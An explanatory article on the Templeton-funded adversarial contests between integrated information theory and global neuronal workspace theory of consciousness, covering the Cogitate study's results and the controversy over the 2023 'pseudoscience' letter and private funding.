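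The $5 million for the human study went to the Max Planck Institute, which shared it among the three leaders and eleven other laboratories. TWCF's *COGITATE* (2025) lists Wisconsin among the participating institutions, along with the French research agency where Dehaene works. The psychologist Yuri Saalmann directs the animal study, according to TWCF's *Testing Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*. His team records from monkeys in Wisconsin, while groups at the Allen Institute and the University of Pennsylvania work with mice. Tononi co-wrote the protocol, but the study's $3.5 million was not a grant to the Center, because Saalmann belongs to a different department.

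One of ARC's smaller grants, $230,000 to Cirelli for work on the PCI in rodents, went to the Center. The Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded a project by Boly. Her team planned to wake 20 epilepsy patients about 250 times in total, ask whether they had been conscious, and compare their answers with recordings from electrodes inside their brains. The comparison could show whether consciousness fades with changes at the front or the back of the cortex.

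TWCF also paid for research on the contests themselves. A $139,692 grant, titled *Study of the Formation, Practice, and Effect of Adversarial Collaboration*, funded sociologists to observe how the rivals turned a theoretical dispute into an experiment.

### What the Cogitate Consortium found

The team behind the human study called itself the Cogitate Consortium. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results of its first experiment in *Nature* that April as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The experiment had 256 participants, which Quanta Magazine rounded to 250. Zimmer (2025) gave the number as 267 in *The New York Times*. The "more than 500" in Reardon's article was the target for two experiments together.

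The consortium used three recording methods because each has a different weakness. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), used with 120 people, locates activity well but follows blood flow, which changes slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), used with 102, detects the brain's magnetic fields almost instantly but locates their sources less precisely. The third method used electrodes that 34 epilepsy patients already had in their brains for medical reasons. These recordings are precise in both time and place, but doctors decide where the electrodes go.

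Participants watched a stream of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and some were turned to the left or right. Before each block, participants learned two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and pressed a button when either appeared. In a block with those targets, letters were irrelevant to the task, though participants still saw them plainly. Brain activity that also appeared for irrelevant pictures was less likely to come from the task.

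| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content of an experience? | The back of the cortex; adding the front gives no further information | The front of the cortex must carry it too | Both carried the picture's category; only the back reliably carried its orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Brief bursts at the front when a picture appears and when it disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; a burst at the front only when the picture appeared |
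| Which areas work together? | Areas at the back stay synchronized throughout | The front briefly synchronizes with visual areas | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure did not support GNWT either |

IIT's clearest failure concerned synchrony. The theory predicts that areas that jointly produce the sight of a face will stay synchronized for as long as the person sees it, but the consortium found only brief synchrony. Boly attributed this to limited sampling. She had some grounds, since only 12 of the patients' electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Yet the MEG recordings, which did not depend on where surgeons had placed electrodes, showed no lasting synchrony either.

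GNWT's main problem was the missing second burst. When a picture vanishes, a person becomes aware of a blank screen, which should enter the workspace as new content. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain did, so the analysis could detect the pattern. Dehaene suggested that participants' minds had wandered before the picture disappeared. Kahneman, who mentored the project's leaders, had warned them that adversaries rarely change their minds and become cleverer at explaining away an unwelcome result. GNWT did better on an exploratory measure of connection, which showed brief links between the front of the brain and visual areas, but the consortium had not registered that measure as the main test.

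IIT's successes deserve less weight than its failure. The consortium counted a prediction as passed if it held for any one feature of the pictures. IIT therefore passed the duration test because its prediction held for category, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still in view. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long a picture lasted. The experiment also never compared seen pictures with unseen ones. Visual areas might well keep responding to a visible picture whether or not they produce the experience of it, so lasting activity there is weak evidence for IIT. Ferrante and colleagues defended leaving out unseen pictures by pointing out that nobody could then blame a failed prediction on a faint stimulus.

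In its summary of the grant, *Accelerating Research on Consciousness: An Adversarial Collaboration*, TWCF had promised "decisive, field-transformative evidence" for one theory against the other. TWCF reported in 2023, when the early results became public, that three judges thought IIT had done slightly better. The *Nature* paper named no winner. The consortium kept its promise to share the data, which are free to download and reuse. Two papers from May 2026, *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* and *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, describe the data. The *Nature* paper did not cover the consortium's other experiment, which Dehaene preferred. In that experiment, faces and objects appeared behind a video game, and players sometimes failed to notice them.

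### Lau's objection about brain regions

*Nature* asked Lau to review the study in 2023. According to Zimmer, his main objection was that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. The title of his review, listed among his writings in The Transmitter's *Hakwan Lau*, begins "Where is the 'posterior hot zone'?" The hot zone is the region toward the back of the cortex where IIT's supporters expect to find the physical basis of consciousness. If its borders are vague, a scientist can draw them after seeing the data to include favorable results and leave out unfavorable ones.

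The paper's treatment of the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe, is an example of the difficulty. In the analysis of whether the front of the brain adds information, the consortium left the sulcus out of the prefrontal areas because it belonged to an extended set of regions for IIT, although a reader would expect it to count as a GNWT region.

The consortium answers that it did specify the regions. The *Nature* paper describes them as predefined and takes their boundaries from standard anatomical atlases. It also reports that adding prefrontal areas did not improve the decoding of pictures under several definitions of "prefrontal". In *COGITATE*, Mudrik said, without mentioning Lau, that the project had forced the theories to provide "a list of specific areas" in place of a rough division between front and back. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of vagueness, and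 IIT's failed prediction of synchrony did not depend on where the hot zone ends. The answer is less persuasive on timing. The paper cites the fourth version of the registration, from December 2022, when analysis was under way. For fMRI and MEG, the consortium refined its methods on a third of the data and tested them on the rest. It had too few patients with electrodes to do this with their recordings, which supplied much of the evidence on duration.

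Lau had a competing interest as a reviewer. His rival theory had dropped out of this contest, and TWCF later funded another contest that included it. But he had made a related criticism in 2019, before there were any results, when he told Quanta Magazine that the location IIT's supporters favor does not necessarily follow from the theory. Tononi's wording in the same article gives this some support. He said he was "willing to bet" that the back of the brain is mostly wired for high Φ and much of the front is not.

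TWCF modeled its contests on Arthur Eddington's measurements of bending starlight during the 1919 eclipse, when Einstein's theory of gravity beat Newton's. Einstein's equations gave a definite figure for the bending, but IIT offers no such figure for a human brain, so the experiment had to test an informed guess about anatomy instead. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could respond to bad results by changing their anatomical predictions and keeping the core. Dehaene, whose theory faced the same limitation, complained that IIT's core had not been put to any real test.

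Several other theories share IIT's guess that consciousness is located at the back of the brain, so a result that favors the back cannot support IIT over them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, makes the same point about shared predictions and concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. IIT's most distinctive prediction in the experiment was lasting synchrony, and that prediction failed.

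### The contests in animals and in Amsterdam

The animal study repeats much of the Cogitate design with a method too invasive for healthy people. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published its plan in February 2026 as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Fine probes will record individual neurons while monkeys look at faces and objects, and while mice see striped patterns or hear tones. On some trials the experimenters will stimulate the prefrontal cortex electrically in monkeys or switch it off with light in mice. If GNWT is right, these interventions should change what the back of the brain represents, and in mice they should weaken that representation. IIT requires only that areas at the back still carry the content. The interventions can show whether the front of the brain makes a difference, which Cogitate's recordings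 could not.

The protocol describes these experiments in the future tense, although the grant was due to end in November 2024. GNWT's supporters have responded to Cogitate by weakening one of their predictions. In the human study, they firmly predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a stimulus disappears. In the animal study, this is only a weak commitment, on the grounds that the burst should occur only if the animal notices the disappearance. IIT's supporters have kept their prediction of synchrony, so their theory could fail on that point again. In its summary of the grant, TWCF promised "definitive evidence" for one theory over the other, but Gibbons and colleagues write that they will not treat their results as definitive proof for or against any theory.

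The Amsterdam contest may reveal more about IIT itself. It sets IIT against two versions of predictive processing, the view that the brain builds perception by constantly predicting its sensory input. In these accounts experience depends on neurons being active, whereas in IIT's causal structure a silent neuron that could have fired may still matter. A theory could place consciousness at the back of the brain without accepting that silent neurons matter, so a test of that claim would bear on IIT more directly than a test of location.

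TWCF's *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory* describes three experiments. One activates neurons in mice with light and measures the effect on behavior. Another examines whether brain connections have changed in patients with blind spots in their vision, and the third combines optical illusions with brain imaging. Cyriel Pennartz directs the project. Potgieter's slides list him among the supporters of predictive coding, so unlike Cogitate's three leaders, he supports one of the theories being tested.

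The project has produced several papers but no overall verdict. One combined brain recordings with computer models to study how people come to report what they see. It found that frontal areas start the activity linked to a report, while the parietal cortex, farther back, controls whether that activity returns to the visual cortex. According to the summary on TWCF's page, current models of consciousness do not explain these separate roles.

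## The argument that private money distorted the field

The worry that donors might favor the wrong kind of consciousness research predates TWCF's first contest results. *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a commentary with 58 authors, raised it while calling for more jobs and grants in the field. The authors included Dehaene and Lucia Melloni, one of the leaders of the Cogitate study, but not Tononi or Koch. At least 21 of the 58 later signed the critics' 2025 paper against IIT.

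Michel and colleagues found that 0.25% of the European Research Council's grants between 2007 and 2017 went to projects on consciousness. At NIH the proportion was a tenth of that, or about one grant in 4,000. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because NIH makes many more grants than the European council and has to cover every kind of disease. NIH had also made several major grants for research on sleep, anesthesia and coma. Americans who study why an awake person consciously sees one thing and not another had the most trouble getting funded.

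Michel and colleagues thought private foundations such as Templeton and Tiny Blue Dot could be an opportunity for these researchers. But they warned against spending too much on complete theories of consciousness that nobody can yet test. Their example of an untestable claim was "the panpsychist view that an inactive set of logic gates could be conscious". Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. They did not name IIT, but IIT does imply that some inactive circuits could be conscious.

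Michel and colleagues also wanted independent experts to review proposals openly, so that foundations would not rely on "arbitrary personal contacts". They admitted that experts without a conflict of interest are hard to find in so small a field. This warning fits Tiny Blue Dot, where Koch is chief scientist and Tononi is an adviser. But Michel and colleagues were describing a risk, and gave no example of a foundation that had chosen badly.

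Bradford, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities*, looked at finished studies instead of grants, using a database of experiments that bear on theories of consciousness. Government-funded studies done only in the United States made up just over 7% of the database, against more than 34% for Europe. Much of this gap arises because only about 10% of the studies were purely American. On these figures, a government helped to pay for roughly seven in ten of the purely American studies, which does not suggest neglect. Bradford and colleagues also describe the 7% as the chance that a purely American study had government money, a much worse result, but this doesn't fit their own explanation of the number. About a quarter of the studies give no clear information about funding, so none of these percentages is exact.

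### The New York event and the letter

On June 23, 2023, more than 600 people came to the Skirball Theater in Manhattan to watch Koch settle a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. In 1998 Koch had wagered a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a simple process in the brain that always accompanies a conscious experience, and he lost. The journalist Per Snaprud was on stage because he had found a tape from 1998 with the terms of the bet, and he describes the evening in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* (2024). Mudrik then presented the first results of the Cogitate study, with a green rectangle for each prediction that had held and a red one for each that had failed, and IIT had the most green rectangles.

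Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, was in the audience. She objected that the format turned research into a horse race and that the public was seeing results before independent scientists had reviewed them. Most of the press reports then mentioned only two theories, although dozens exist. Chalmers, who helped organize the evening, told Snaprud that the organizers had wanted public attention and had succeeded "perhaps a little too well", and that it might have been better to release the results more quietly.

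Lau, Peters and a few others drafted an open letter, *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, which appeared online in mid-September with 124 signatures. The signatories complained that the press had presented IIT as a leading and tested theory, when the Cogitate study had tested only predictions with little logical connection to the theory's core. They considered the theory as a whole untestable. They also warned that belief in it could affect the treatment of coma patients and policy on abortion, stem cells and AI. They did not mention funding in the letter.

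The charge about money comes from the 2019 commentary and from what Lau has said outside the letter. He hoped the letter would reach young researchers, policymakers, journal editors and funders, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* (2023), a reprint of a *Nature* news story. He said they were all "very easily swayed by the media narrative". So funders' behavior was one of his reasons for writing the letter, though he and his co-authors left it out of the text.

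Lau also wrote a companion paper in his own name. In the passages that the neuroscientist Nicole Rust quoted online, he attributes IIT's popularity mainly to "a few authoritative figures" and to populist appeal. He also complains that its proponents discuss the "spiritual dimension" of their science with the alternative-medicine advocate Deepak Chopra. He does not mention donors in these passages, although he could have brought up TWCF's interest in spiritual questions.

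The critics later expanded the letter into a journal article, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), in which they argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. In a box headed "Misrepresentation and promotion", they blame media coverage and public endorsements for misleading people about the evidence, but concede that this alone would not make a theory unscientific. Again they do not discuss funding. They declare no competing interests, although Lau has a rival theory and at least two of the other signatories have had TWCF money. Such declarations mostly concern financial gain, so this one is not improper, but it does not show which critics have a stake in the dispute.

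### Lau's case against donors and the press

Lau gave his argument in full when Snaprud interviewed him in Tokyo in June 2024. Public agencies have spent little on consciousness research, so researchers need private foundations and have to stay on good terms with billionaires. "It's all personal connections, all about what's in the media," Lau said. Researchers therefore take their latest findings straight to journalists, who exaggerate them to attract readers. The resulting false success stories lead funders to put money into bad science, IIT in particular. Lau considers the problem structural and blames no single person. In the abstract of his essay *The End of Consciousness*, he also argues that media hype influences journal editors and, through them, jobs and peer review.

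Researchers broadly share his view that money is scarce. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (2018) had 249 respondents, about 40% of them experts on the subject, and most thought grants for consciousness research were harder to get than grants in other parts of neuroscience. A shortage of public money may explain why Tononi looked to donors to support IIT, but his laboratory did not depend on them to stay open, because NIH has paid it millions of dollars for research on sleep.

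The shortage may also be easier to fix than Lau suggests. Bradford and colleagues attribute part of it to vocabulary, since few members of a federal review panel will know what "qualia" or "supervenience" means. They advise applicants to define every term and avoid jargon. Governments outside the United States do fund the field. The South Korean government, for example, funds Lau's present employer, the Institute for Basic Science.

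IIT's critics, like its supporters, have taken money from TWCF. In 2020 the foundation gave Peters a three-year grant of $234,000, according to UC Irvine's *Advancing consciousness research* (2020), almost exactly what it gave Albantakis to study causation and free will. Peters's project, which she ran with Brian Odegaard, a University of Florida psychologist who also signed the letter, was meant to help young researchers win federal grants.

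In March 2022 the two brought 20 of these researchers to Washington to meet program officers from NIH, the National Science Foundation and the research offices of the Navy and the Air Force. The researchers developed project ideas in small groups, pitched them and got the officers' feedback. A panel that included Peters and Odegaard later chose eight projects and gave them about $150,000 in all to collect preliminary data that would strengthen applications for federal funding. Bradford and colleagues, who include both organizers, state that TWCF had no role in planning the workshop or choosing the projects.

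TWCF, a private foundation, was paying to make the field less dependent on private foundations, and it gave the job to two people who soon afterwards denounced IIT, a theory it had supported. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that TWCF's money bought loyalty to IIT. Contacts did matter, but Lau had been invited to the first workshop too, and TWCF also funds a project on higher-order theory that Odegaard works on.

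The evidence that IIT's advocates courted the press is stronger. In PAC Lab's *Statement on the IIT Letter* (2023), Odegaard listed quotations to explain why he signed. Koch had called IIT "the only really promising fundamental theory of consciousness" in *The New York Times* in 2010 and "the only dominant theory we have" on NBC's website in 2017. Neither was a fair description of a field with several competing theories. Odegaard worried that such statements also affect funding, because he was trying to persuade federal officials to support the field and did not know what to tell them about IIT.

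Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who did his doctorate under Tononi, checked the five news articles that the letter's signatories cited. He reports in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2023) that all five described the results as mixed. None called IIT "dominant" or "well-established", and the two that used the word "leading" also applied it to GNWT. Hoel no longer works on IIT, though a neurotechnology company sponsored the post. His check answers the complaint about the 2023 coverage well, but it does not address Koch's earlier statements.

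Hoel also argued that nothing was sinister about publicity before peer review, because funders routinely promote the studies they pay for. He suspected that the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) had written the press release itself, having funded the study "to the tune of 20 million dollars". That figure was the reported budget for the whole series of contests, about four times what this study cost. His general point is fair, and TWCF was restrained in its own account, telling readers that the results "did not perfectly match up" with either theory's predictions. But a common practice can still mislead people, so Peters's objection to showing unreviewed results in a theater is still valid.

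Lau has asked whether IIT became a leading theory through academic acceptance or through "popular noise". *A bibliometric evaluation of the impact of theories of consciousness in academia*, by Yeung, Cushing and Lee, compared the academic and social media impact of five theories in 2022, including IIT, global workspace theory and quantum theories. Cushing and Lee later signed the critics' 2025 article, but other researchers can repeat counts of this kind. Hoel accepts that people mention IIT more than its rivals on social media, and attributes this to its greater ambition. But respondents to the 2018 survey overall rated global workspace theory the most promising. IIT's fame therefore seems to exceed its standing among researchers, as Lau believes, but the survey also suggests that years of publicity had not persuaded most of them. Neither the counts nor the survey can show whether any funder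 noticed the publicity.

Lau's conclusion that publicity steers money toward bad science has the least support. In the interview he identified no grant that a foundation made because of press coverage and no better project that went unfunded as a result. Koch was praising IIT in *The New York Times* three years before TWCF made its first grant to Tononi, which is consistent with Lau's account but equally consistent with a donor who read about the theory, consulted some scientists and liked the idea.

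*When theories become movements*, a sociological study of the controversy, attributes IIT's rise not only to resources from TWCF's contests but also to the appeal of its mathematics, a steady presence at major conferences, and high-status supporters with ties to Nobel laureates. Tononi had worked with Gerald Edelman and Koch with Francis Crick, both Nobel laureates, long before either foundation funded IIT. The contests cannot fully explain why IIT did better than its rivals, because GNWT took part in the first one on the same terms.

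Whether the money went to bad science depends on the grant. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that research on the complexity of brain activity, including the PCI, is "assuredly scientific", although they deny that it supports IIT. By that standard, TWCF's grant for Cirelli's work on the PCI in rodents was reasonable. Under the heading "Overreach", however, they criticize IIT's claims about free will and the nature of existence, and three of TWCF's other grants funded work on such subjects. These grants are the best evidence for Lau's conclusion. But John Templeton was interested in such questions before IIT existed, so the press is not needed to explain the grants.

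Some of what Lau dislikes is common to the whole field. Mudrik (2025) cites an analysis which found that an experiment's methods alone predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results. Scientists with public grants can choose a favorable method as easily as those with private ones. Hoel has since admitted to similar problems among consciousness researchers in *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He writes that because no opinion about consciousness can really be proved wrong, many of his colleagues have been content to promote a "pet theory" and grow jealous about funding.

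### The letter's effect on public funding

Chalmers thinks IIT has many problems, but he compared calling it "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He worried that policymakers who heard that IIT is pseudoscience would conclude that all consciousness research is. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) connects this concern with funding. If he is right, the letter could make public money scarcer and donors more powerful, which is the opposite of what Lau wants.

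The evidence for such damage is thin so far. A few weeks after the letter appeared, one of Mudrik's doctoral students defended her dissertation in Tel Aviv. The examiner, a neurobiologist from outside the field, began by asking why they were talking about consciousness at all, since "we've just heard that it's pseudoscience". This doesn't show that anyone lost a grant, but scientists from outside the field also sit on the panels that review grant applications. Odegaard wrote in the week after the letter that the federal officials he had dealt with were encouraging, though most of those conversations must have taken place before the letter appeared.

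Some of the letter's defenders see the danger in too little criticism. Garret Merriam, commenting on the Daily Nous article, argued that a field earns trust by criticizing its own weak theories, provided the criticism is correct. *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) makes a stronger but inaccurate claim, that the real harm came from a quarter of a century in which IIT went largely uncriticized. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, published a well-known attack on the theory in 2014, and the bibliography of *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026) lists further objections from 2016, 2018 and 2019. Klincewicz and colleagues say critics had also raised their concerns in an earlier open letter to NIH, a major public funder, about the ethics plan for its brain research program. Fewer people noticed these earlier criticisms.

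Tononi told Snaprud only that some people "accuse others of their own sins". Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied more fully in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025). They describe the accusation as a sign of crisis in the dominant approach, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation, and they present IIT as its challenger. Zimmer quotes them as saying that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". Each side believes it is resisting a more powerful opponent. Both could be right, because the critics are thinking of IIT's prominence in the newspapers and Tononi of the computational approach's dominance among scientists.

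In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge in the same journal and considered what the field could learn from the clash. They point out that consciousness became an orthodox scientific subject only about three decades ago. Anil Seth co-wrote the 2019 commentary and rejected the word "pseudoscience" when the letter came out, which shows that a scientist can want foundations to choose more carefully and still think that IIT belongs to science.

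Lau told Mudrik in Tokyo that the field was "doomed" and that he was giving up consciousness research to run a brain-imaging laboratory in South Korea. Templeton World Charity Foundation is paying sociologists to study its contests, and they plan to ask researchers who took no part how the contests affected the field. Those interviews should be better evidence than the anecdotes either side has offered so far.
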